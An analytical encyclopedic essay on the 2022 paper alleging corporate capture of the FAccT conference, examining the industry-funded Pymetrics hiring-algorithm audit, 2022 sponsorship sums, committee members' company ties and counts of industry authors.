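# Young, Katell and Krafft's 2022 paper on corporate influence at the FAccT conference

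## The FAccT conference and the charge of corporate capture

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic conference on the harm that algorithmic systems can do and ways to reduce it. These systems help decide, for example, who gets credit, insurance or parole. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, presented at the 2022 meeting in Seoul, Young, Katell and Krafft argued that technology companies had captured the conference. They claimed that the companies take part so enthusiastically because doing so certifies their commitment to ethics, and that this entanglement spares them a confrontation with the people their products have harmed.

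Young, Katell and Krafft base their argument on one case study and do not measure industry influence statistically. The case is a 2021 FAccT paper, an audit of hiring software that the software's maker partly funded and co-wrote. They also list sponsors for 2019 and 2021 and give a minimum count of committee members who work for companies. They do not count how many FAccT authors work in industry, and they give no sums of money. They cite earlier work by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at top American computer science departments have taken Big Tech funding, but that statistic describes professors, not the conference.

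### How FAccT works

The conference first met in 2018 and was called FAT* until January 2020. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, hosts it. Conferences are the main place to publish in computer science, as Klaudia Jaźwińska explained in March 2022 in *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). A FAccT paper is therefore a full publication. The first goal in the conference's strategic plan (FAccT, 2019) is to remain the "top-tier publication venue" in its area, and the fifth is to stay "an independent conference not beholden to anyone". Simson and Long (2026) describe a forum that brings academics together with civil society and government representatives, so acceptance at FAccT can carry a finding well beyond the field.

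Two committees run the conference from year to year. FAccT's (2023) bylaws, last amended in October of that year, give an Executive Committee of seven to nine people powers like those of an executive board. It manages the choice of each meeting's location and organising chairs. The Steering Committee had 72 members when Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) listed them in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*. It is closer to an advisory board, though it approves new Executive Committee members and can object to sponsors and vote on them. Its members declare that they act as individuals and not for their employers.

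Neither committee picks the papers. Programme chairs recruit reviewers, who work double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. This keeps well-known authors from being favoured, but it also means that a reviewer may not notice when authors are assessing their own employer's product. The bylaws require a check for conflicts of interest in review, but it covers only conflicts between reviewers and authors, not those between authors and what they study.

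Sponsors can give only unrestricted money and get no say over the programme. Young and colleagues allege something less direct than sponsors choosing papers.

### Conflict of interest and capture

A conflict of interest is a tie, financial or otherwise, that could bias a person's judgement or reasonably appear to. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) gives the examples of an author who evaluates a product their employer sells and an author who uses a company's research funding to evaluate that company's product. Corporate capture occurs when an institution meant to examine companies comes to serve their interests, with or without direct orders. Jaźwińska describes the capture of technology research as companies funding it strategically, "in a way that serves their own agenda".

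Evidence of conflicts of interest in individual papers is not necessarily evidence that a conference has been captured, or vice versa. A conference with careless rules might publish several conflicted papers without being under anyone's control. It might also be thoroughly captured even though no author in its proceedings has a conflict of interest, if funding has determined which questions people ask.

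### The comparison with medicine

Young and colleagues illustrate capture without orders with the work of the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway on how the tobacco industry shaped twentieth-century health science. For decades, the industry funded a wide range of scientists whose work did not threaten it, such as those studying heredity and cancer, without giving them instructions. Industry lawyers then cited this work as independent evidence that the link between smoking and lung disease was uncertain. Although any given study could be honest, the industry's choice of what to fund delayed regulation that would have saved lives.

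Reviews of drug trials have measured how industry funding relates to research findings. Bekelman and colleagues (2003), one of the reviews that Young and colleagues cite, pooled earlier studies of bias and found that the odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.6 times as high when industry funded the research (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* also reports this figure. A newer Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues (2017), *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers and found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

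The figures 3.6 and 1.34 can describe the same result, because the first is a ratio of odds and the second is a ratio of probabilities, or risk ratio. If 65 of every 100 independently funded trials favour the new treatment, a risk ratio of 1.34 means that about 87 of every 100 sponsored trials do, and the odds ratio for those two rates is about 3.6.

The finding is awkward because Lundh and colleagues saw no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better on blinding. However, the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A company can run a sound trial and still word its conclusion favorably, or leave other trials with unwelcome results unpublished.

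Later work mostly points the same way. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports results favouring the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. By contrast, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found no link between industry funding and the size of the effect in cardiovascular trials. However, only 12% of its trials lacked industry money, which left few to compare with the industry-funded ones.

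Some of this carries over to computing. Young and colleagues recall that Jack Dorsey, then head of Twitter, cited research from Cortico and an MIT lab to the US House of Representatives as independent, while Twitter was collaborating closely with both. Tobacco lawyers used the same tactic, and tobacco money also came without instructions, so FAccT's rule against sponsors interfering in the programme does not by itself refute the charge of corporate capture.

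The method used to measure sponsor bias in medical trials cannot be applied to FAccT. It works in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within one area are often similar enough to pool, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains. FAccT publishes theory, interviews, system-building and policy analysis, which share no outcome that could be compared for sponsor bias, and in 2021 it did not require full funding disclosure at the review stage. Sponsor bias is also hard to measure in social media research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that only one paper in five indicated ties to industry, but that only one in five was likely to be independent of it once reviewers' and editors' ties were also counted. The analysis could test for bias only in the papers' broad topics, not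 in their findings.

The trial figures also concern money for a particular study, whereas a conference sponsor pays into a general fund. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) reports that there is little research in any discipline on the effects of that kind of money, and that most of it is qualitative work or case studies in medicine and public health. The medical evidence therefore gives good reason to look for selection and slanted framing at FAccT, but no estimate of how much there is.

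### From Palantir to the letter of December 2021

The campaigns against conference sponsors started at other conferences, with Palantir, a surveillance and data-analysis company. In 2016 the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference stopped taking Palantir's money after participants pulled out and one of them called the sponsorship "privacy-washing", as Jaźwińska recounts in Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding*. In 2018 a coalition of 15 groups protested against Palantir's $39 million contract to maintain a database of immigrants for US immigration enforcement. Researchers from Cardiff and Amsterdam then withdrew from that year's Amsterdam Privacy Conference, which Palantir was sponsoring. This led to the Funding Matters campaign, which asked computing conferences to write criteria for sponsors that would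 protect academic independence and take account of human rights. In 2019 scholars in the United States called on the Privacy Law Scholars Conference to drop Palantir too. The same year, Young, Katell and Krafft's group organised a panel on industry funding, "Patron or Poison?", at another ACM conference.

The sponsor in question at FAccT was Google. Timnit Gebru, a co-founder of the conference, co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her after she refused to retract the paper or take her name off it. Google says she resigned, and its head of AI said the paper had "ignored too much relevant research", Times Higher Education reported. In February 2021 Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, a programme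 co-chair of FAccT, alleging that she had taken confidential documents.

A little over a week later, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship. Michael Ekstrand, the sponsorship co-chair, told VentureBeat (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*) that the Executive Committee thought Google's money would not serve the community and would "impede the Strategic Plan". The conference kept the sponsorship of DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google.

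FAccT publicly dropped a powerful sponsor around the time it published the paper at the centre of the dispute, so it is hard to call the conference wholly captured. But the committee was reacting to a scandal, and it left the question of principle to a later revision of the sponsorship policy. Ekstrand said that Google could apply again on equal terms.

The Steering Committee took up the argument by email in late November and early December 2021. On 9 December a group of researchers wrote privately to the Executive Committee under the heading "direction, perception, and priorities". Young and colleagues list nineteen names on the letter, including their own three and those of Meredith Whittaker and Alex Hanna, both former Google employees. According to their summary, the group objected to the lack of mandatory funding disclosure, to work on controversial technologies without serious political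 analysis, to audits that the audited firms sponsored and co-wrote, and to the dominance of predominantly white institutions in the Global North. Young and colleagues made most of this complaint public in their 2022 paper, with a named example.

### The argument about manufactured consensus

Young and colleagues start from the fact that companies both pay for FAccT and help to run it. For the 2022 conference, Microsoft advertised itself as a sponsor and, on the same page, listed 17 accepted papers and its people on both committees. The organisers acknowledge in FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* that outside contributions raise concerns about the conference's independence.

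In a comment under Jaźwińska's first post, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that she had shown no evidence that companies controlled the research agenda. He suggested that companies might have hired so many professors that academics were now setting the agenda inside the companies. Jaźwińska replied in her second post that sponsors can influence research without helping to choose papers. She argued that by deciding which conferences to support, they help to create a ranking of prestige, which affects who submits work and who attends. This mechanism is plausible, but she illustrates it with examples and does not measure it.

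The FAccT proceedings include both industry-funded studies and work sharply critical of industry, under one banner and after the same review. Young and colleagues argue that this presents them as "of like kind and authority", though they come from people with very different interests. It hides disagreement, so outsiders see a field that has agreed on a technical, apolitical and unregulated kind of AI ethics. This is what they mean by manufacturing consensus. The companies gain a community that appears to have assessed them independently, while people harmed by algorithms remain at the margins.

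The claim depends on outsiders, such as customers, journalists and legislators, assuming that papers published in the same proceedings agree with one another. Specialists do not assume this, and any academic proceedings include papers that contradict one another.

Young and colleagues conclude that scholars who publish at FAccT, review for it or help to organise it add to its standing, which extends to every paper in the proceedings. Critics who take part therefore end up endorsing, "even unknowingly", research they would otherwise reject. Young and colleagues draw here on Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, who held that academic criticism of the university ends up helping to legitimise it. By the same reasoning, FAccT gained some credit for tolerating dissent when it accepted and published Young and colleagues' paper.

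The argument is difficult to test from inside the conference, because critics who stay away can be counted as excluded and critics who attend can be counted as lending it their authority. Better evidence would have to come from cases outside the conference in which someone used acceptance at FAccT as a seal of approval. Young and colleagues offer one such case, the hiring-software company Pymetrics, which later marketed its product as "independently audited".

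## The hiring-software audit at the centre of the paper

Pymetrics sold employers a way to screen job applicants with online games. In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston, led by Christo Wilson, checked whether its software followed a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. The company paid the university for the work, and four Pymetrics employees later co-wrote the paper about it with the Northeastern team. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, presented at FAccT in March 2021, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to a long list of exclusions and limitations.

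### How Pymetrics scored applicants

For each job, Pymetrics had 50 to 100 of the client's best current employees play twelve games based on psychological studies. The games yielded 64 measurements of how a person played. Pymetrics then trained a machine-learning model to distinguish these employees from a sample of past players. Applicants played the same games, and the model scored them by their resemblance to the employees. The software typically recommended applicants who scored above the 50th percentile and highly recommended those above the 70th.

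Before releasing a model, Pymetrics tested it on a separate set of more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered their gender and ethnicity, with each group equally represented. It compared the groups' pass rates at both cut-offs. If the rates were too far apart, its data scientists looked for another combination of measurements that would pass the test. Pymetrics said it released no model if they found none.

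### The four-fifths rule

The definition of "too far apart" comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a result below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. If 50% of men and 42% of women are selected, the ratio is 42/50, or 0.84, which passes the test. If 38% of women are selected, it is 0.76, which fails.

Small samples can produce a low ratio by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore count a ratio below 0.8 as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. They divide the difference between the two rates by its standard error and require a result of at least 1.96. For rates of 50% and 38%, the result is 1.71 with 100 applicants in each group, which is too low, and 2.42 with 200 in each group.

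Young and colleagues write that the tool showed "no more than a 20% bias" against any protected category. The paraphrase is loose because the rule concerns the ratio of two rates, not the gap between them. Rates of 50% and 42% pass with a gap of eight percentage points, but rates of 16% and 12% fail with a gap of four. The ratio also does not show how much of a gap is due to bias.

Their list of the classes that US law protects is also wrong. It matches the nine protected characteristics in Britain's Equality Act 2010, including "gender reassignment" and "marriage and civil partnership". US federal law covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin under the Civil Rights Act, and age, disability and genetic information under other statutes. The error does little harm to their argument, but it makes the audit sound broader than it was, because the auditors looked at two gender groups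 and five racial or ethnic ones.

### What the auditors tested

Pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal manuals and eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One notebook was a blank template. Six came from recent clients, and Pymetrics chose five of those at random. The eighth came with the full data behind a finished model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

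The auditors found that the code calculated the four-fifths ratio correctly and that the models did not use race or gender as inputs. They then acted as a dishonest client and gave the system fabricated employee data, such as data for a workforce consisting largely of white men. Each time, the software either found a model that passed the four-fifths test or produced no model.

The human side of the process was less secure, because the software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without running the bias test. To prevent this, Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors judged reasonable.

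The auditors last tested the handling of missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, Pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than others, so this method could have distorted the bias test. The auditors refilled the gaps in the test data using six other methods, and the model still passed at the cut-offs Pymetrics normally used.

Wilson's team at Northeastern took their definitions of internal and external audits from earlier work by Raji and colleagues. A company's own staff carry out an internal audit, while an external audit is done by outsiders who have no association with the company and no privileged access. The team fitted neither description, so they called theirs a "cooperative audit".

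### Money and control

Northeastern University's contract with Pymetrics set a fixed price of $104,465. Wilson posted the contract and the budget on his web page *Algorithm Audits*. He also posted an agreement he had to sign before seeing the code, in which he promised not to take a job with any of Pymetrics' competitors. The money went to the university as a grant. Wilson and colleagues say all of it arrived before they delivered their findings, so that Pymetrics could not make payment depend on a good result. The contract allows for that order but does not guarantee it, because the last third of the money was due within 30 days of the project's end and the final report within 60.

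The team had considered working for free, but decided that doing so would exploit the graduate students involved and set a precedent that would shut out auditors without other income.

An auditor paid a fixed fee still has an interest in being hired again. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that financial dependence on clients can "fundamentally undermine the public value of the audit", but it rates the Northeastern audit highly. It calls the audit "much more thorough" than one that HireVue, another hiring-software company, bought from a consultancy. The consultants read documents about a single assessment and did not analyse HireVue's data or models themselves. Brookings also points out that academics have other means of support. However, it faults the Northeastern team for not publishing bias statistics for the finished models. It also advises auditors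 not to assume good faith, but the team assumed that the code and data they received were representative, and checked this only by watching an employee build a model.

Young and colleagues think the audit paper's authors would probably not have submitted it if the results had gone against Pymetrics. This is conjecture, and the contract is partial evidence against it. Pymetrics could read the findings 30 days before publication, ask for the removal of trade secrets, start fixing any problems and have the fixes described in the publication, but it could not edit the findings or block their publication. The Northeastern team could therefore have published unfavourable results without the company. But the two sides agreed to write a joint paper only after the audit was over, and it is hard to imagine Pymetrics' chief executive signing a paper that said her product had failed.

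### Company employees as authors

Frida Polli, the chief executive of Pymetrics, is listed last of the eight authors, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior author. According to a footnote, Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results". Readers can partly check this because the Northeastern team also published the report it wrote alone, with one section on model training removed at Pymetrics' request.

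The two versions mostly agree, but they differ on whether the auditors could improve on Pymetrics' model. The joint paper says they trained new models with other ways of filling in missing data and "were unable to find an alternate model that outperformed" the original in fairness or predictive performance. It leaves out the results "for brevity", but Wilson, Mislove and colleagues give them in the report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. They describe one alternative as the "fairest" overall, although its recall, the share of strong employees it correctly picked out, was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the original. Another was about as fair as the original and had slightly better recall, at 0.77.

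The joint paper's sentence is therefore too strong, and the error favours the company. Little was at stake, because the fairer model's advantage appeared at the 80th percentile, a stricter cut-off than Pymetrics normally used, and the auditors warned that the results might not apply to other data. There is no evidence that anyone at Pymetrics wrote the sentence, but it resembles the slanted wording of some sponsored drug trials.

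### The agreed scope

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question Pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule or of the groups it compared. They also agreed not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black men or Asian women. According to the joint paper, Pymetrics was interested in such combinations but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to protect groups that regulators do not recognise.

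Within these limits, the auditors chose their own tests and say they kept them secret, apart from warning Pymetrics that they might use synthetic data. The tests were less secret than this suggests, because the contract's work plan already mentioned experiments with training data from a workforce that was 90% or 100% white men, which is close to one of the attacks they later tried.

Young and colleagues object that fairness means much more than passing a regulatory threshold, and that the audit paper ignores the unequal power of employers and applicants. They accuse it of treating fairness with "a casual violence". That is harsh, since the audit team set out to check whether a company did what it said it did, and acknowledged that the four-fifths rule might put legal compliance ahead of other kinds of fairness. But such a narrow audit can mislead people who hear the result without knowing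 what was tested. The audit did not cover whether the games identified people who would do the job well. Wilson said of that task in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), "I don't feel entirely qualified to do that work." In the same article, Ryan Carrier, who runs a group that promotes audit standards, dismissed reports like those on Pymetrics and HireVue as "a consulting gig".

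### What the reviewers could see

FAccT's reviewers did not know who had written the paper, so they could not have known that half of the authors worked for the company being audited. Young and colleagues suspect that reviewers may not have known about the funding either. But the published descriptions of the contract and the grant twice refer to Northeastern as "Major University", apparently a placeholder left over from the anonymous version. If so, the reviewers probably read that Pymetrics had paid for the audit and accepted the paper anyway. The acknowledgements, where many readers would look for funding, list only a grant from the National Science Foundation.

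Young and colleagues point out that Wilson was on FAccT's Executive Committee when the conference accepted the audit paper. They offer no evidence that he influenced the decision, and the committee does not choose papers.

### "Independently audited"

Young and colleagues cite a page on Pymetrics's website, about inviting outside experts to examine its code, as evidence that the company exploited FAccT's acceptance of the audit paper. They date the page to 13 May 2020, when the audit was still under way and ten months before the conference paper. Unless Pymetrics rewrote the page later, it cannot have been using FAccT's name to promote itself there.

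The contract let Pymetrics use Northeastern's name and logo in a first press release and circulate it for marketing, so the company could use the university's reputation before the conference was involved. Polli later mentioned the Northeastern audit in Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* while welcoming a New York law on hiring algorithms. The best support for the critics' claim is a remark in HR Brew that people could read the "peer-reviewed results" on Pymetrics' website, since the peer review came from FAccT.

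Young and colleagues also object that Pymetrics called the audit external when it was not, by the definitions its own authors cite. The objection is fair, although the joint paper also uses the phrases "an independent audit" and "external algorithm auditors". HireVue drew sharper criticism for how it used its audit. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reported widespread accusations that the company had used a narrow review as a publicity stunt.

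Young, Katell and Krafft disclosed a social relationship with the founder of Parity, which they called a competitor of Pymetrics, and Young's internship at Microsoft Research within the previous two years. They reported no financial tie to any company the paper affected. Parity may compete more with the auditors than with Pymetrics, since Brookings lists it among firms that audit algorithms.

Wilson and his co-authors appear not to have answered the criticism in print. Wilson was still giving talks on the audit in December 2022, when he was on the programme of MIT AI Ethics' *Algorithmic Audits in Economic Context* (2022).

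### What happened to real applicants

Pymetrics changed owners in August 2022 and now belongs to Harver, which sells hiring software. In a white paper on Harver's website, Pymetrics still promises to "proactively debias each of our algorithms" and to check models frequently once they are in use (pymetrics, 2023).

Bommasani and colleagues have since examined how the models treated real applicants. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But US guidelines apply to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide discrimination. For example, if an employer hired only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the totals could still be equal.

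Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, even after a correction for the number of tests. About 26% of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. The true extent may be greater, because most applicants did not state their race.

This does not show that Wilson's team misread the code. They tested models before release, on Pymetrics' own balanced set of past players, and warned that these players might not resemble the people applying for a given job. They were reassured by the company's claim that it retested models on real applicants and withdrew any that failed, but they did not audit the retesting. The contract's work plan had included examining the company's review of models after about a year in use, so Pymetrics does not seem to have forbidden the subject. On this evidence, the audit's narrow scope did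 more damage than its funding. A reader who took "passed the audit" to mean that the software treated applicants fairly would have been wrong about a substantial number of jobs.

Compulsory audits do not necessarily solve the problem. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software, and the city's guidance lets vendors pool data from several employers. *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the published results, found that many tools could be breaking the four-fifths rule once missing demographic data are taken into account.

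The 2026 study, which also appeared at FAccT, depended on a company's cooperation too. Pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that gave it no power to edit, restrict or veto the research, and no Pymetrics employee is an author. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the researchers acknowledge their findings could discourage other vendors from sharing data. They want the law to give independent researchers access to such data.

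## Counting industry money, organisers and authors at FAccT

The Pymetrics audit is one of the hundreds of papers FAccT has published. Young and colleagues support their wider claim about the conference by briefly describing who funds it and who runs it.

Five of the eleven sponsors in 2019 were companies: DeepMind, Google, Microsoft, Spotify and Twitter. The rest were philanthropic organisations such as the Ford, Knight and MacArthur foundations. In 2021, five of the eleven sponsors were clearly companies: DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Twitter. OpenAI could be counted as a sixth, although a non-profit body controlled its commercial arm. The other five were the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations, the philanthropic funder Luminate, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute.

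Young and colleagues write that the "primary sponsors and supporters" of FAccT are companies. In 2019 companies were a minority of the sponsors and supporters named, and a list without amounts cannot show which were the primary ones. Gifts in 2022 ranged from $5,000 to $75,000. If the 2021 gifts fell within the same range, the six companies that gave that year could have provided anything from 7% to 95% of the sponsorship money.

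Young and colleagues found that at least one Executive Committee member and at least nine Steering Committee members listed a technology firm, such as Google, IBM, Microsoft or Sony, as their affiliation. They do not say how large either committee was. They add that other members had major industry grants or past jobs in industry, but do not count them.

Young and colleagues also describe two events that companies hosted around the 2020 conference in Barcelona. Facebook gave a reception in a restaurant that resembled a wine cave, and Google's AI Ethics team rented a flower shop for a day-long fair of activist groups, including the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. Young and colleagues call the fair FAccT's most successful example of featuring activists, but they think it also gave Google a "radical valence" among those attending.

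### What sponsors paid in 2022

Barocas and Hildebrandt published the missing sums a year later, using figures from Michael Ekstrand, the former sponsorship co-chair.

| Sponsor, 2022 | Type | Amount | Share of sponsorship |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| DeepMind | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Sony AI | Company | $75,000 | 20.5% |
| Luminate | Foundation | $75,000 | 20.5% |
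| Sloan | Foundation | $20,000 | 5.5% |
| LG | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| MacArthur | Foundation | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Naver | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Twitter | Company | $10,000 | 2.7% |
| Microsoft | Company | $5,000 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | | **$365,000** | **100%** |

Companies gave $260,000 of the sponsorship money, or 71%, so Young and colleagues were right about the year they published. But total sponsorship made up less than half of the conference's $775,000 income, and company sponsorship about a third. Registration fees brought in $187,000, and a special ACM fund supplied $223,000.

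Barocas and Hildebrandt put the cost of the essential parts of FAccT at $386,500 and conclude that, without sponsors, registration fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short. But the items they list as essential (the venue, streaming, the online platform, event management and ACM's fee) add up to $336,500 in their table of expenses. The total reaches $386,500 if it includes $50,000 for invited speakers, whom they elsewhere class as desirable but not essential. The shortfall would therefore have been closer to $150,000.

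Foundations gave $105,000, which would have reduced the gap to about $45,000, and ACM's special fund would have covered the rest several times over. FAccT could therefore have met in 2022 without company money, but the event would have been much more basic. The other $450,000 of spending went on catering, speakers, a programme for diversity scholars, and travel and accessibility grants, and losing $260,000 would have removed more than half of that. The ACM money was also a one-time gift. In a year with the same costs and no such gift, registration fees would have had to rise by about a quarter just to pay for the essentials without company money.

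Companies have since become a larger share of the listed sponsors, rising from five of eleven in 2019 to seven of nine in 2025. In its press release for the 2025 conference, *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* (2025), ACM thanks seven companies: Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and TikTok. The other two supporters are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and a research centre for trustworthy data science. The Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations and Luminate no longer appear. ACM gives no amounts, so the companies' share of the money may have risen, fallen or stayed at around 71%.

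### Committee members with company ties

Barocas and Hildebrandt also counted committee members with ties to companies that often sponsor FAccT. They found two among the six members of the Executive Committee, one at Google and one who divided her time between Microsoft and a university. They found 18 among the 72 members of the Steering Committee, or a quarter. Seven of those 18, including Barocas, had ties to Microsoft.

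The 18 seem to include two people at Truera and Abridge, AI companies that do not appear among the sponsors for 2019, 2021, 2022 or 2025. Without them, the share falls from 25% to 22%. Seven of the 18 also had a university post. The other eleven listed only a company, which is close to the "at least nine" in the 2022 paper.

Companies evidently did not get seats on the Steering Committee in proportion to the sponsorship money they gave. Microsoft had more members than any other company but gave the least of any sponsor. Amazon gave fifteen times as much and had one member, who was also a professor. Luminate gave the same amount as Amazon and had no members. A likelier reason for Microsoft's seven seats is that it employs many researchers in this field. Companies also pay the salaries of many of the organisers, as Young and colleagues point out, and the conference's accounts leave out this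 contribution.

A quarter of the seats could matter in a close vote on a sponsor. Under the rules Barocas and Hildebrandt describe, the committee accepts a sponsor unless most votes cast are against it. If all 72 members voted and the 18 in that quarter all supported a company, 37 of the other 54 would have to vote against it to reject it. However, there is no evidence that the 18 vote together, and the committee rejected both Google and Meta in 2022.

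A count of employers also misses other ties. Christo Wilson, who led the Pymetrics audit, was one of the 72. The review lists him only under Northeastern University, although Pymetrics had paid the university for his team's work. The committee also included a critic of the conference, Krafft, who co-wrote the 2022 critique.

### How many authors work in industry

Young and colleagues do not count authors, but Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has counted them in its yearly AI Index, which sorts FAccT contributors by affiliation into education, industry, government, non-profit and other. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists 5 authors with an industry affiliation in 2018, 31 in 2020 and 53 in 2021, or 7%, 13% and 18% of the totals in the same chart. In the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), industry appears to account for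 181 of 772 entries in 2022, or 23%, while academics still made up about two-thirds.

The "entries" must be authors or their affiliations, although the charts in both editions are labelled as numbers of papers. The text of the 2022 edition refers to authors, and the totals for 2018 to 2021 add up to 783. For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) downloaded the complete proceedings for those years and got only 224 papers, including 38 extended abstracts. The charts also do not show how Stanford HAI classed someone with both a university post and a company job, a common arrangement on FAccT's Steering Committee.

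The newest of these figures is four years old, and the conference has grown since. FAccT accepted 325 papers in 2026 from a record 985 submissions. The programme chairs break the accepted papers down by subject but not by the authors' employers or funders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists only volume and geography under its heading on academic research into responsible AI. The 23% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the current share.

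### Comparison with other computing conferences

FAccT has an ordinary number of company sponsors for a computer science conference. *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences*, published in July 2026, covers 172 leading conferences from 2000 to 2024, though not FAccT. It records 19,124 sponsorships by companies across 2,670 meetings, an average of just over seven per meeting. FAccT had seven in 2022 and seven in 2025. A few conferences attract a large share of the sponsors, and one computer vision conference had more than 100 in 2017. Like the lists in the 2022 paper, the study counts sponsors but not the amounts they gave.

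FAccT is unusual in its funding from foundations, which supplied 29% of its sponsorship in 2022. Barocas and Hildebrandt contrast this with Klaudia Jaźwińska's survey of the 25 top computer science conferences, in which no non-profit organisation or government science agency was among the ten leading sponsors. ACL, the main conference on language processing, lists 16 sponsors for 2026, nearly all of them companies, and its organisers tell them it "could not take place without" their support. By this standard FAccT depended less on industry than its peers did in 2022, but most of its foundation sponsors were gone by 2025, which may have narrowed the difference.

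Authorship is harder to compare because studies count it in different ways. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. They labelled an affiliation as industry if brand names or abbreviations such as "Ltd" suggested a for-profit company. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of papers over the whole period and on more than a third of papers in 2024. Only 2.68% of papers came entirely from companies.

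These percentages are close to the 23% for FAccT, but they measure the share of papers with at least one industry author, not industry's share of all authors. If ten papers each have four authors, one of whom works for a company, industry accounts for 25% of the authors but contributes to 100% of the papers. If the company employees all wrote together instead, the same 25% of authors would account for only about a quarter of the papers. Industry's share of FAccT papers in 2022, by Bosten and Kleinberg's method, could therefore have been well above 23%.

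Even within one field the figures vary widely. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, sampled 100 papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference, and found that 44 had an industry author. Using much the same rule, Bosten and Kleinberg found 36% that year across all the venues they studied. Aitken and colleagues also cite an earlier count in which industry's share of the field's papers that year was 13.3%. Such percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which venues were counted and how industry was defined.

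### What would show influence on publication

Sponsor lists and author counts show that companies are present at FAccT. The budget shows how much the conference relied on their money in one year, and the committee lists show who could influence decisions. None of this shows whether companies have changed what research FAccT publishes.

Young and colleagues cite two findings about the content of the proceedings. Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2022) read papers from FAccT and its sister conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and judged that most gave only shallow attention to the harm that AI does to marginalised groups. Laufer and colleagues found an outsized focus on machine learning and quantitative work on fairness, at the expense of policy and governance. One would expect this if companies had steered the field towards technical problems, but also at any conference that computer scientists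 helped to found and largely fill. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the subjects that industry and academic authors choose, and neither finding, as Young and colleagues use it, includes such a comparison.

Laufer and colleagues also surveyed people involved in FAccT, and respondents raised concerns about its industry connections. One wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Such testimony is useful because it describes how influence could work, but only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, and those with a complaint may have been more willing to reply.

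An author's employer is a poor guide to what the author writes. Timnit Gebru worked at Google when she co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and Young and colleagues treat Google's attempt to suppress the paper as an example of industry interference. Counting affiliations would show at most that someone from Google had written for FAccT, not that Google had tried to suppress the paper.

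Funding data are also incomplete. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses a database that takes funders from papers' acknowledgements, and it warns that companies also support research with models, data and computing power. This method would miss the Pymetrics audit, because its acknowledgements leave out the company's payment, but a count of affiliations would include it. A fuller measure would combine funding and affiliations and add reviewers, as *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* did for another field. FAccT had 640 reviewers in 2026 and 126 area chairs overseeing them, and none of the counts above includes either group.

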